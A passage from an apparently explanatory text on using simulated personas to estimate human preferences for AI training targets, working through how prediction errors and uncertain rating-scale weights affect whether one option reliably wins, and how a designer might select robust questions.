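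A designer who uses personas must therefore defend two separate claims. The first is that the personas predict what people would report, which she can support with the validation studies and calibration described earlier. The second is that her weights are reasonable, which requires a bridging assumption, a range or a rule of fairness.

Errors in the personas' predictions also limit how wide a range the designer can tolerate. Suppose each persona's rating gap could be wrong by 5 points. Ana's preference for A might then be as small as 15 points and Ben's for B as large as 15, so A is sure to win only if b is above 1. Knowing that b is between 0.6 and 1.5 was enough to guarantee that A wins when the ratings were exact, but it isn't enough with these errors.

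The designer could sort thousands of questions like those in Mazeika and colleagues' simulated assembly by whether the ranking holds throughout the range of scale differences she allows for. She could train the AI system on the questions where it holds and describe those targets as robust to those differences. If she leaves out the other questions, the system will still choose one way or the other when they come up, following whatever preferences it already had. For those questions, she can ask more people, measure scale use more precisely, or apply her rule and label the result as a decision about fairness.
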